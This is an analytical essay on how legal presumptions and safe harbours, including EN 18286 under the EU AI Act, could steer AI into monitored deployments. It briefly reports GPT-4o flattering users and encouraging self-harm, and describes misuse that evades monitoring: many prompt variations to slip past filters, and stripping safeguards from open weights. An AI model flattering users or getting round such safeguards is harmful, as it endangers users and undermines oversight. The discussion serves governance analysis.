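# Legal presumptions and safe harbours as a way to steer AI into monitored use

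## What legal presumptions do and what counts as monitored use

A legal presumption requires a court or public authority to accept one conclusion once someone has proved another, usually simpler, fact. A safe harbour protects people who meet stated conditions from some or all liability or penalties. Legislators use both to reward a particular way of making or running a product without forcing everyone to adopt it. European product law has worked this way since 1985, as the European Commission explains in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions. Legislation sets the essential requirements, standards bodies write the technical detail, and a manufacturer that follows the right standard counts as compliant. The EU's 2024 AI Act extends this method to AI systems in high-risk uses.

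Legislators may want to reward people for running AI systems where somebody can see what the system does and stop it. Whether a legal reward can achieve this depends on exactly what the law offers and what it requires in return.

### The burden of proof

Suppose the lid of a kettle comes loose and the owner is scalded and sues the maker. The owner has the burden of proof, which has two parts. The burden of production is the duty to bring enough evidence for the court to consider the point. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the court, which in most civil cases means showing that the claim is more likely true than not. A judge who finds the evidence evenly balanced must rule against the party that carries the burden of persuasion. The burden therefore matters most when evidence is thin, as it often is with AI. The only record of what a system did on a given day may be a log that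 one party holds, and sometimes nobody kept a log.

A presumption changes this starting position. Once one side proves a basic fact, the court accepts a further conclusion unless the other side rebuts it. Two statutes can both create "a presumption" but shift different burdens to the other side. In the weaker form, only the burden of production moves. The US Supreme Court applied this form to employment discrimination in 1981. Once the employee has made an initial case, the employer must produce evidence of a lawful reason for its decision, but the employee still has to persuade the court. In the stronger form, the burden of persuasion moves as well, so the other side loses if the evidence is balanced.

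Before a regulator, however, the manufacturer usually has to show that its product meets the legal requirements. A presumption of conformity lets the manufacturer show instead that it followed a recognised standard. An authority that disagrees then has to establish where the product falls short.

### Five grades of protection

The law can give a maker more or less credit for precautions, such as following a published standard for kettle lids.

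1. Evidence of care: the court weighs the maker's precautions along with everything else. The kettle maker shows the jury its lid tests, and the jury may still find it careless.
2. Rebuttable presumption: once the maker proves that it followed the standard, the court or authority treats the product as compliant until someone proves otherwise. An inspector who doubts the lid has to demonstrate the defect.
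3. Affirmative defence: the maker defeats even a well-proved claim if it proves the conditions that the statute sets. The owner proves that the lid failed, and the maker wins anyway by proving that it tested every batch as the statute requires.
4. Full immunity: the statute bars the claim, however strong the evidence. The judge dismisses the scalding case without hearing how the lid failed.
5. Prior approval: an authority examines the design before sale, and its decision covers every unit built to that design. The authority tests a sample kettle and shops may then sell all the others, much as carmakers obtain type approval for a new model.

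The list runs roughly from weak to strong, but prior approval does not really belong on the same scale, because it settles whether the maker may sell, and a scalded buyer may still be able to sue. People also use the term "safe harbour" loosely, for affirmative defences, immunities and plain reductions in fines. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, uses the term for an arrangement in which a company that finds its own violations through systematic auditing, discloses them promptly and corrects them can receive reduced penalties or immunity, except in certain serious or bad-faith cases.

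Where no statute offers a firm more, its precautions count only as evidence of care, the lowest grade of legal protection. *Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on tracing legal responsibility for what AI systems do, treats robust safeguards, human oversight mechanisms and the choice of training constraints as concrete evidence of whether a developer took reasonable care. It also notes that a company's internal safety reports and risk analyses are admissible to prove that it knew of a danger or could have foreseen it. A firm with only this protection that monitors its system closely is therefore also creating records that can be used against it.

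### Five features of a monitored configuration

A monitored configuration is a way of deploying an AI system in which an identifiable party logs its use, can detect problems, and can intervene or withdraw the system. A law can reward such a configuration only if an inspector can check for it. Five features make it checkable, and the fifth goes beyond this definition.

For use to count as monitored, an injured person or an authority must be able to name the organisation responsible for that particular deployment. The EU AI Act divides this responsibility between the provider, which develops the system and places it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it in its own work.

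That party has to keep logs that let it produce the record of a given session some weeks later. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the JRC, the Commission's in-house science service, suggests that logs include at least timestamps, software versions, user actions and decisions.

Storing logs is separate from detection, because a firm can store logs that nobody searches. Detection also takes time and a large volume of requests. *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, a policy from the AI company Anthropic in force since June 2026, explains that some attacks show up only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. A filter that examines each request alone and then discards it could miss the pattern.

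The party also needs the power to cut off a user, change the safeguards or take the system out of service. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o. After an update in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version.

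Finally, the party reports serious incidents to a public authority. California already requires this of developers of the most capable models. Without such reports, a problem may be known only to the people with the most reason to keep quiet about it.

### One model offered three ways

The weights of a model are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who holds them can run the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* arranges release options along a spectrum, from models that no outsider can use to fully open-source ones. The table shows one model at three points on this spectrum: the developer runs it for everyone, a business customer runs its own application on top of it, or the developer publishes the weights for download.

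| Feature | Developer hosts | Business customer hosts its application | Anyone downloads the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible party | The developer | The customer for the use, the developer for the model | Whoever runs the copy, often unknown |
| Logs | With the developer, unless a customer has switched them off | Tool use with the customer, model requests with the developer | Only what the user chooses to keep |
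| Detection | Across all accounts | Each party sees its own part | Indirect signals only |
| Intervention or withdrawal | Complete | The customer can stop its application; only the developer can change the model | None over copies already downloaded |
| Reporting | The developer can report what it sees | Either can, in part | No central party sees the incident |

When the developer hosts the model, all five features are possible, though hosting alone does not supply them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which argues against publishing the weights of the most dangerous models, notes that a host can monitor usage, limit request rates, revoke access, update safeguards, and discontinue the model. But some developers let enterprise customers turn off the logging of inputs and outputs entirely, according to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect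 AI systems that escape control. Such a deployment has a responsible party and an off switch but fails the logging part of the test.

The business customer's case is harder to grade because the features are split between different parties. *Signals in the Noise* describes an organisation that runs an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with software tools) in its own cloud environment and calls the model through the developer's interface. The developer logs each call to the model, and the organisation logs what the tools did. *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026) finds that such a customer may be able to log inputs, outputs and tool calls at its own gateway, but has no access to the weights or the model's internal traces, and the vendor may change the model while the customer is using it. A business that ran a licensed copy of the weights on its own servers would have full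 control over that copy, and the developer would see nothing. That deployment would count as monitored use only if the business had built the logging and detection itself.

Once the weights are public, the developer loses these powers over every copy. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls the model "impossible to retract" and says there is no central point from which to observe its use. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI could not have recalled gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million monthly downloads, the way it recalled GPT-4o. They add that users can trivially disable any filter shipped with the weights. Developers can still embed fingerprints that help trace modified versions, or infer likely misuse from abuse of similar models that they host. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* acknowledges that these indirect signals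 do not fully make up for the loss of direct monitoring.

Use of an open-weight model can still be monitored. A hospital could download one, run it with logs, alerts and a named officer in charge, and report incidents to its regulator. That deployment would meet all five tests, while a copy of the same model on a private laptop would meet none. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* lists private local use, independent auditing and less dependence on a few providers among the benefits of open weights. A rule that rewarded only developer-hosted use would put all three at a disadvantage.

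### Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's release of 9 November 2026 clearly separates the model from its configuration. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 is open to all users and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes Mythos's more permissive safeguards as the only difference between the two.

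When a safeguard flags a cybersecurity or biology query, a less capable Claude model usually answers in place of Fable, according to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*. When the company launched the first such pair in June, it explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that without safeguards, people could misuse the model's cybersecurity abilities to cause serious damage. It tuned the safeguards conservatively, accepting that they would catch some harmless requests, and reported that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

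Logging varies too. Fable models retain prompts and answers for 30 days by default, which many businesses, especially in regulated industries, found hard to accept. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes a compromise worked out with more than 100 of them. The customer can keep the logs in its own cloud account, Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of them for signs of serious misuse, and any flag goes to the customer's own staff. The system entered public beta on 24 November, as Eduard Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*. Until it was available to them, eligible customers could use Fable 5.2 with no retention. In November 2026, the same model was therefore running with 30-day logs, with customer-held logs, with no retained logs, and with looser safeguards for approved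 organisations. Judged by the five features, these are different configurations, and the one without retention fails. The customer-held version does well on logs and detection, but the customer decides whether to report a flag to an authority.

No legal presumption rewarded Anthropic for any of this. A statute that protects such configurations will also protect firms that would have chosen them anyway, so only the additional firms that choose them count as its effect. But Anthropic is only one company, and it sells to large banks whose security chiefs helped to design the logging system. A developer without such customers may face much less pressure to monitor. A firm can also reverse a choice it made voluntarily.

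### Two rival claims

Supporters of legal rewards claim that presumptions concentrate AI use where oversight exists. They reason that if a firm has less to prove when it runs a monitored configuration, that configuration becomes cheaper to offer, and users adopt the products on sale. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) makes a similar proposal. A developer that keeps its model closed would be held responsible for every reported effect of the model, and would have to show that the model did not cause a reported harm. A developer that registered its training and operating practices with a public authority would instead be assessed against a recognised standard. The paper accepts that this would slow development. It argues from principle and offers no measurements, and its scheme rewards registration, which identifies a responsible party but does not by itself produce a log or an off switch.

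The opposing claim is that presumptions keep immature safety practice in place. A standard records what its drafters knew when they wrote it. A firm that meets the standard has little further legal reason to improve, while a rival with a better but unlisted method has to prove compliance without the help of a presumption. The JRC's 2024 brief found that existing international standards did not address many modern AI systems, including generative ones, and that work on the new European standards was running slower than expected. Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society group, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the writing of AI standards. The Commission answered that it follows the drafting closely and assesses each standard before it can give rise to a presumption.

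Anthropic's record gives the second claim some support. Under its June policy on direct access, the company held the logs and a small group of approved reviewers examined flagged conversations. By September it had announced a design in which customers could hold the logs and review flagged conversations themselves. A presumption drafted in June around logs kept by the developer would not have protected the newer design.

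The two claims can both be true, since the first is about where AI is used and the second is about how good the oversight is there. If the first is right, the share of AI use in monitored configurations should rise after a law grants protection, and rise more than it does among comparable firms the law does not cover. If the second is right, protected firms should do only what the standard requires, while the best unprotected firms move beyond it.

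## How a presumption changes a firm's choice between monitored and unmonitored use

A firm that sells an AI service can run it with or without monitoring. Monitoring costs money, slows the service and puts off customers who want privacy, but it also makes harm less likely, which lowers what the firm expects to pay in damages and penalties. A presumption lowers those expected payments further, but only if the firm monitors. Simple algebra shows when this reduction changes the firm's decision. It also partly supports both rival claims, because the same term that attracts firms to monitoring weakens their reasons to improve it.

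### The firm's calculation

The chance that the service causes serious harm in a given year is q_u if nobody monitors it and q_m if the firm does. L is the baseline liability for one such event, meaning the damages and penalties the firm expects to pay without a presumption or safe harbour. The full yearly cost of monitoring, including staff, storage, lost speed and lost privacy, is c. The share of L that the presumption removes is s.

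A firm that does not monitor expects to pay q_u × L. A firm that monitors pays c and still expects to pay q_m × L. Monitoring is the cheaper choice when

c < (q_u − q_m) × L

A presumption shrinks the monitoring firm's expected payment to (1 − s) × q_m × L, so the condition becomes

c < (q_u − (1 − s) × q_m) × L

The second threshold exceeds the first by s × q_m × L, which is the whole of the reward.

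In an invented example, a firm's chance of causing harm is 2% a year without monitoring and 1.5% with it. Harm creates €10 million in liability, monitoring costs €100,000 a year, and the presumption removes 80% of liability for monitored use. Without the presumption, the firm expects to pay €200,000 a year if it does not monitor and €250,000 if it does (€100,000 for monitoring and €150,000 in liability), so it would monitor only if monitoring cost less than €50,000. With the presumption, expected liability under monitoring falls to €30,000 and the total cost to €130,000. The firm then chooses to monitor, and would do so as long as monitoring cost less than €170,000.

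The value of s depends on how strong the protection is. If injured people would win 50 of every 100 claims without the presumption and 10 with it, and awards stay the same size, s is 0.8. Full immunity makes s equal to 1, and s is close to zero where precautions count only as evidence of care. Even a complete safe harbour may cover only some of the claims a firm faces. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes shielding participating AI developers from tort claims (private suits for injury or loss) over users' misuse of their models, while leaving them exposed under civil rights, consumer protection and other statutes. If misuse claims made up €6 million of the €10 million, full protection against them would make s 0.6 and the threshold €140,000. The paper also considers ending this protection once property damage reaches, for example, $500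 million, which would leave the firm exposed to the disasters that worry it most.

### The largest reward for the weakest monitoring

The reward is s × q_m × L, so it grows with the harm that monitoring fails to prevent. The table uses the same invented numbers and varies only the quality of the monitoring.

| Chance of harm with monitoring | Most the firm will pay for monitoring, no presumption | Most it will pay with the presumption | Added by the presumption |
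|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (prevents nothing) | €0 | €160,000 | €160,000 |
| 1.5% | €50,000 | €170,000 | €120,000 |
| 1% | €100,000 | €180,000 | €80,000 |
| 0.5% | €150,000 | €190,000 | €40,000 |

In the first row, the firm would spend up to €160,000 on monitoring that prevents no harm, because the monitoring gives it legal protection. With the presumption, monitoring that prevents three-quarters of the harm is worth only €20,000 more to the firm than monitoring that prevents one-quarter, compared with €100,000 more without it. If a statute requires only that a monitoring system exist, firms will therefore choose cheap, ineffective systems unless somebody checks that they detect anything.

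The presumption also weakens the incentive for a firm that already monitors to do it better. Suppose a new detection tool would cut the chance of harm from 1.5% to 1%. This would save an unprotected firm €50,000 a year in expected liability, but a protected firm only €10,000. If the tool costs €30,000, the unprotected firm buys it and the protected firm does not. The worst case is firms that would have monitored anyway because their costs were under €50,000. The presumption saves each of them €120,000 a year in expected liability and removes most of their financial reason to improve.

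In ordinary product cases, American courts were long reluctant to clear a manufacturer merely because it met a standard, according to *The Use of Independent Standards*, from the Mackinac Center, a Michigan think tank. They apparently feared that protected manufacturers would stop developing safer products. Michigan's 1978 product liability law let the jury consider evidence that a manufacturer had met a standard, but did not make it a defence.

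In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1983), each party chooses how much to spend on care, and the regulator must set a single standard for everybody because it cannot see how dangerous any one party is. The paper shows that a standard used alone should suit a party of average risk, so more dangerous parties take too little care and safer ones too much. If parties also face liability, and it is not too weak, many take more care than the standard requires because of what an accident would cost them. This lets the regulator set a lower standard than it would without liability.

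A presumption in favour of firms that meet the standard removes some or all of that liability. Shavell's standard is compulsory and a presumption is optional, so the two cases do not match exactly. But the result still matters for drafters, because a standard that works well as a minimum alongside full liability will be too low if meeting it also removes the liability.

One response is to remove less of the firm's liability. In the example, the firm switches as soon as s passes one-third. At 0.4 it would pay €190,000 with monitoring and €200,000 without, and the better detection tool would still save it €30,000. Raising s from 0.4 to 0.8 would save the firm more money without changing its choice, and the public would lose some of the later improvement. However, legislators do not know each firm's c, and protection just high enough for one firm will be too low for a firm with a higher c.

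The law could also leave the monitoring firm's liability alone and make unmonitored use more expensive. The Texas law professor Susan Morse (2016), in *Safe Harbors, Sure Shipwrecks*, compares safe harbours with their opposite, rules that mark certain conduct as a definite violation. According to *convergence versus bunching* (2015), a blog post written shortly before the article came out, the article argues that the two kinds of rule create different incentives. Suppose that, in the model, a statute raised liability for unlogged use by 60%. The firm would expect to pay €320,000 without monitoring and €250,000 with it, so it would monitor, and its threshold would be the same €170,000 that the presumption produced. A better detection tool would still be worth the full €50,000. However, the firm would pay €250,000 a year instead of the €130,000 it would pay under the presumption, which would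 give it a much stronger reason to leave the market or move abroad.

### When liability is low

If baseline liability L is close to zero, so is every term in the formula, and the presumption doesn't change the firm's choice. In the example, the presumption makes the firm switch to monitored use only if L is between about €5.9 million and €20 million. Above that range, the firm would monitor without it. The presumption also fails where legislators remove the underlying duties. Colorado did so when it repealed its AI law, removing the liability that made a defence worth having.

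Shavell gives two reasons why a firm may expect to pay less than the harm it causes. The harm may exceed the firm's assets, even if the firm is large. Or nobody may sue, because the harm is hard to trace to its source or is spread thinly over many people. His examples are health and environmental risks, but both reasons also apply well to AI systems. In his model, a party chooses its level of care as if the harm were the smaller of the true harm and its own assets, multiplied by the chance of a suit. If a firm with €20 million in assets could cause €40 million of harm and has a 50% chance of being sued, it behaves as if the harm were €10 million, which is the L of the worked example.

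Whether the firm's switch to monitored use benefits society depends on the gap between liability and harm. Monitoring cuts the chance of harm by half a percentage point. If the harm is €10 million, the same as the liability, monitoring prevents €50,000 of expected harm a year but costs €100,000, so the presumption has made things worse. If the harm is €40 million, monitoring prevents €200,000. The break-even point is €20 million, which is also the level of liability at which the firm would have monitored without a presumption. The two figures match because a firm that has to pay for all the harm it does already monitors whenever monitoring saves more than it costs, so a presumption can only add monitoring that costs more than it saves. The case for a presumption therefore depends on liability being lower than harm, but a presumption lowers liability further.

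Injured people may get little of the gain. These figures assume that all of L is compensation. At a harm of €40 million, unmonitored use causes an expected €800,000 of harm a year and the firm pays €200,000 in compensation, which leaves €600,000 uncompensated. With monitoring and the presumption, expected harm falls to €600,000 and compensation to €30,000, which leaves €570,000 uncompensated. Society gains €100,000 a year after the cost of monitoring, and €70,000 of that goes to the firm. At a harm of €10 million, injured people are fully compensated under unmonitored use, but with monitoring and the presumption they bear an expected loss of €120,000 a year. To avoid this, a legislature could pair the presumption with insurance or a compensation fund.

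A better argument for presumptions in AI also comes from the chance of escaping a suit. The model so far has assumed that L is the same with and without monitoring, but a firm's logs also help claimants. Suppose keeping logs raises baseline liability from €10 million to €14 million because more claims succeed. The monitoring firm then expects to pay €210,000 in liability, more than the €200,000 it would expect to pay without records, even though it causes less harm. It would refuse to monitor even if monitoring were free. With the presumption it expects to pay €42,000, and would accept monitoring at any cost up to €158,000. Here the presumption mainly cancels a penalty that liability law places on keeping records.

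Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, names four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation. Two of them, the inability to pay and the chance of escaping suit, make up the gap just described, and both favour going beyond ordinary liability. Another, which side knows more about the risk, usually counts against a presumption for AI, since a developer knows its own system better than the people who drafted the standard, and protection encourages it to follow their judgement over its own. The last, administrative cost, could go either way, because a presumption can shorten lawsuits but somebody has to pay for checking that the monitoring is real.

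Firms may also monitor because it is profitable. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models one AI provider that supplies several competing businesses, and finds that the pursuit of profit might lead both the provider and those businesses to invest in safety. Commercial benefits reduce c, which falls below zero if customers will pay extra for a monitored service. A presumption then gives the firm a financial benefit for monitoring it was already doing.

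### Vague duties and clear lines

Outside a safe harbour, the law usually requires something like "reasonable care", and a firm learns what that meant only after a court has ruled. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985), issued by the US Federal Trade Commission's economics bureau, presents a formal model in which this uncertainty can lead a firm to take too little care or too much, even if the firm is indifferent to risk and the courts' errors are evenly spread.

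Two forces pull in opposite directions. A careless firm may get away with it, so each euro of harm it prevents saves it less than a euro. But extra care also makes a court less likely to find the firm at fault, and a firm that escapes a finding of fault escapes the entire bill. Let x be the amount of risk a firm takes, H(x) the expected harm and F(x) the chance that a court finds x unacceptable. At the socially best level of risk, the firm's incentive to go further depends on the sign of

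(1 − F(x)) × H′(x) − F′(x) × H(x)

where the dashes mean the rate of change as risk rises. If the result is positive the firm takes too much risk, and if it is negative the firm is too cautious.

For example, a firm that causes €200,000 of expected harm a year and has a 50% chance of being held liable expects to pay €100,000. Better logging would reduce the harm to €190,000. If the chance of liability stayed at 50%, the firm would save only €5,000 by preventing €10,000 of harm, so it would probably do too little. If the logging also cut the chance of liability to 40%, the firm would expect to pay €76,000. It would then spend up to €24,000 to prevent €10,000 of harm.

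A presumption replaces this gradual slope with a fixed threshold. Firms below the threshold gain a large reward for reaching it, and firms that exceeded it in the hope of impressing a future court can safely drop down to it. The true loss of incentive to improve may be larger than the earlier drop from €50,000 to €10,000, because the model held L constant and so counted only one benefit of a better detection tool, a lower chance of harm. Under a vague duty, the tool would also have improved the firm's prospects in court, which matters much less to a protected firm. But some of the lost effort may have been wasteful. Calfee and Craswell show that where uncertainty makes firms too cautious, damages should be multiplied by less than one, which is roughly what a partial presumption does.

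Firms seem to value certainty in itself. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, argue that large, well-advised companies will accept less favourable rules if the rules are clear. A presumption may therefore attract more firms than we would expect from its other benefits, and a legislature might be able to offer less and still get the same response.

Uncertainty can also stop a firm from offering a service at all, an option that the model leaves out. In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, the economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) model courts that sometimes mistake safe firms for unsafe ones, and the fear of this keeps useful products off the market. The damage matters most where a product benefits society more than it benefits its maker and the government cannot pay a subsidy. A regulator can help by assessing designs in advance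 and limiting the liability of firms whose designs it finds safe. If it never passes an unsafe design, it should remove their liability altogether. If it sometimes does, full protection is still right when unsafe products without precautions do more good than harm. Otherwise, compliant firms should face reduced damages. Schwartzstein and Shleifer suggest that complete protection might suit vaccines but not aeroplanes. Their safe harbour goes to designs that need no extra precautions, whereas a monitoring presumption rewards a precaution. Regulatory mistakes matter in both cases, so an authority that cannot yet tell good AI monitoring from bad has a weak case for setting s at 1.

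*Safe Harbors Aren’t Safe For All* (Morse, University of Texas School of Law, 2025) discusses how firms behave around a clear line. For example, lobbyists who learn that nobody will question them if they spend up to $10 on food and drink for an official tend to spend exactly $10. In another example, the Texas state education agency told school districts in 2004 that their special education policy would not raise an audit flag if no more than 8.5% of their students were in special education. Over the next decade, the statewide share fell from 11.7% to 8.6%. The agency had not made 8.5% a legal limit, but administrators wanted to avoid an audit.

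The Texas case supports the model's prediction that firms gather at the line, but it also shows a harm that the model misses, to people outside the safe harbour. *The Truth About Safe Harbors* (Morse 2025) finds this harm especially likely where intermediaries apply the rule, because treating the safe harbour as compulsory is cheaper and less risky for them. If a statute protected AI use only where the developer keeps the logs, a hospital that ran an open-weight model and kept excellent logs itself would break no law. Its insurer might still refuse cover, and a cautious procurement office might choose a product that qualifies. The presumption would then steer more use than its s implies, including some that was already well monitored.

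### Use that moves out of reach

The firm in the model chooses whether to monitor use of its service, but customers who dislike logging can leave. They can download an open-weight AI model and run it privately, where nobody monitors them and the presumption has no effect. The firm counts the lost fees as part of c, but not the harm these customers go on to cause.

How much this matters depends on who leaves. Suppose the firm has 1,000 customers who together create the 2% yearly chance of harm, and 100 of them leave when monitoring starts. If they are typical customers who value privacy, and their risk doesn't change, the overall chance of harm falls to 1.55%, compared with 1.5% if nobody had left. But people who plan to misuse a model have more reason than others to avoid logs. Suppose the 100 who leave accounted for half the risk, and monitoring would have worked only by catching them. The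 overall chance of harm then stays at 2%, and the €100,000 does nothing to reduce it. The chance of harm could even rise if those who leave switch to a downloaded model, since its safeguards are easy to remove.

The firm's own record would improve, because its customers' average chance of causing harm would fall from 2% to 1% once the dangerous customers had left. An authority that counted incidents only at protected firms would record this as a success. To find out whether a presumption reduced harm, somebody has to estimate what happened among the users who left, and they are the hardest to observe.

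The presumption could also bring some users back to hosted services. It cuts the firm's yearly cost from €200,000 to €130,000, and competition could push the firm to pass on part of the saving as lower prices. That might attract people who run their own models mainly to save money. Lower prices work best on ordinary users and hardly at all on someone who is avoiding scrutiny.

A provider might also move to a country where liability is close to zero and serve its customers from there. The presumption makes this less tempting because it lowers the cost of staying from €200,000 to €130,000, whereas a penalty on unmonitored use would have raised it to €250,000. But EU product rules apply to what a company sells in the EU wherever it is based, so a provider can lawfully escape them only by giving up its European customers. An individual with a downloaded model has no such market to lose, and may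 have so few assets and so little chance of being caught that no reduction in liability is worth anything to them.

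## How harmonised standards create a presumption under the EU AI Act

From December 2027, the EU AI Act's requirements will begin to apply to providers of new high-risk AI systems. Providers may choose their own technical means of meeting these requirements, but Article 40 gives a presumption of conformity to those that follow a harmonised standard (a European standard written at the Commission's request) once the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal. In October 2026 the Commission cited the first such standard for AI, EN 18286, which describes how a provider should organise its quality management.

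### From legal requirement to cited standard

The process starts with the essential requirements for high-risk systems in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, which cover risk management, data, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for deployers, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For example, a high-risk system must record events while it runs, but the Act does not specify the format of a log entry.

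The Commission then asks the European standards organisations to supply the detail. For AI it turned to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. It sent a first request in May 2023 and replaced it with the *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). The Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas the standards should cover. Eight match essential requirements, and the other two are quality management and conformity assessment. CEN and CENELEC must report every six months on their progress and on how they have helped small firms and civil society groups to take part.

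Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC created in June 2021, drafts the harmonised standards. Seven Commission officials attend as observers, according to the European Commission's reply to the Ombudsman. They have no vote and do not write the text, but they explain what the Act requires and point out problems early. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope of individual standards and how the standards fitted together.

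For quality management, JTC 21 could not reuse the international standard for AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), as it stood, because the Commission concluded that its concept of risk and overall objective differed too much from the Act's. Firms that had already adopted it therefore gained no presumption of conformity. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reproduces part of the October 2025 draft of JTC 21's own standard, EN 18286, in which "quality" means compliance with the Act. In ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, quality also includes what customers expect. An annex matches the draft's clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001, which should save firms that already use that standard some work.

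CEN put this draft out to public enquiry, the stage at which anyone can comment. The formal vote closed on 11 June 2026, and CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. CEN's members must turn every new European standard into a national one without changing it. EN 18286 will therefore apply with the same wording in 34 countries, including some outside the EU such as the United Kingdom, but adoption alone has no effect under the AI Act.

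The Commission still had to decide whether to cite the standard. It can hire outside consultants for this check, but for AI it relies on its own staff, who use a checklist that the Commission agreed with CEN and CENELEC. A standard must be consistent with EU law and clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests must be reproducible. Part of the expertise for the check comes from the AI Office unit that supplies five of the seven observers in JTC 21, so some of the people assessing the drafts know them well but also helped to steer them.

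The Commission cited EN 18286 on 14 October 2026 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, nearly three and a half years after the first request and a year after the public enquiry draft.

### What the presumption covers

Under *Article 40* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), a system has the presumption only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations". Each harmonised standard shows that extent in an annex, usually called Annex Z (Annex ZA in EN 18286), with a table that matches clauses to provisions of the law. One row could, for example, pair the clause on reporting serious incidents with the part of the Act that requires a reporting procedure. Following a clause that appears in no row may be good practice, but it does not create a presumption. If a legal provision is missing from the table, the firm has to prove compliance with it without the presumption.

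According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, EN 18286 mainly serves Article 17, which requires providers to run a quality management system. This fits awkwardly with Article 40(1), which grants the presumption to high-risk systems for the requirements in Section 2, and to general-purpose models for their own obligations. Article 17 is in Section 3 and regulates the company, not the system. Under the Commission's checklist, which also focuses on products, a standard should set requirements for a product's design and properties, but not for a company's competence or resources.

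Read literally, Article 40(1) would not let a standard create a presumption for Article 17. The Commission evidently takes a wider view, since it asked for EN 18286 and cited it. Legislators seem to agree, because in 2026 they added a passage to Article 40(2) that refers to a presumption for both sections. A firm that relies on the standard is probably safe, but a court is unlikely to settle the point before the duties apply.

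Suppose an inspector visits a company whose software ranks job applicants and which claims to follow EN 18286. If the company's handbook meets the standard but staff ignore it, the company does not conform and no presumption arises. If the system keeps no logs, following EN 18286 does not excuse the company, because record-keeping is a separate requirement. The presumption matters when the company follows the whole standard and the inspector still thinks its quality management falls short of Article 17. The authority then has to disprove conformity, but neither Article 40 nor the Commission's FAQ specifies how strong the authority's evidence must be.

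The inspector would in effect be arguing that the standard itself is too lax. EU law has a separate procedure for that complaint. A member state or the European Parliament can lodge a formal objection, and the Commission then keeps, restricts or withdraws the citation.

The presumption also applies only to the Act's own requirements. A rejected applicant who sues for discrimination relies on other law. In a comparable case, *James Elliott Construction* (C-613/14, 2016), an Irish builder had bought defective stone. The EU's Court of Justice held that the presumption of fitness from a harmonised standard did not settle whether the stone was of acceptable quality under Irish sales law. In the previous section's model, this kind of presumption reduces the penalties a firm expects to pay but has little effect on its damages, although a court may treat compliance with a standard as evidence of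 care.

Discrimination raises a further difficulty, because the AI Act protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* reports that harmonised standards had never been used to certify respect for fundamental rights. It argues that technical standards cannot do this, because violations depend too much on context and require a judge. The draft of EN 18286 partly avoids the problem by setting out a process, including an annex on how providers should consult people whose rights the system may affect, but a company could follow that process carefully and still sell software that discriminates.

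### A management system before a log

Quality management was the only one of the ten areas with a cited standard in October 2026. European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated 21 October 2026) describes standards for the other nine as still under development. The table compares the October 2025 draft of EN 18286 with the five features of a monitored configuration.

| Feature | What the draft of EN 18286 asks of the provider | Standard with the technical detail, October 2026 |
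|---|---|---|
| Responsible party | Assign roles, responsibilities and authority | EN 18286, cited |
| Logs | Choose and document a way to meet the record-keeping requirement | Logging, in development |
| Detection | Run a post-market monitoring process | Accuracy and robustness, in development |
| Intervention or withdrawal | Run processes for changes and for failures to meet requirements | Human oversight, in development |
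| Reporting | Run a process for reporting serious incidents | EN 18286, cited |

A firm can therefore be presumed to manage its monitoring properly before any cited standard specifies what its logs must contain or how a person should be able to stop the system. The early presumption covers the features that an inspector can most easily check on paper. This comes close to rewarding a firm merely for having a monitoring system, and the previous section's model predicts that such a reward leads to cheap, ineffective monitoring.

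The damage is limited because the provider must still prove, without a presumption, that its logging and human oversight meet the Act, and because the draft requires it to choose and document an approach for every essential requirement. The provider can use cited harmonised standards, common specifications (which the Commission can issue as a substitute), other standards, or its own solution. The draft's example of another standard is EN 62586-2, which specifies how much aggregated data to log for each type of event. A provider may use that standard, but doing so creates no presumption that its logs are adequate.

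The standard also does little to steer AI use towards places where somebody can intervene. It applies to any organisation that provides AI systems, whatever its size or location. A provider that hosts its system and sees every request can qualify for the presumption, and so can one that ships software to run on customers' own machines. Hosting should make post-market monitoring cheaper, which may give the first provider a small advantage, but the presumption does not increase that advantage.

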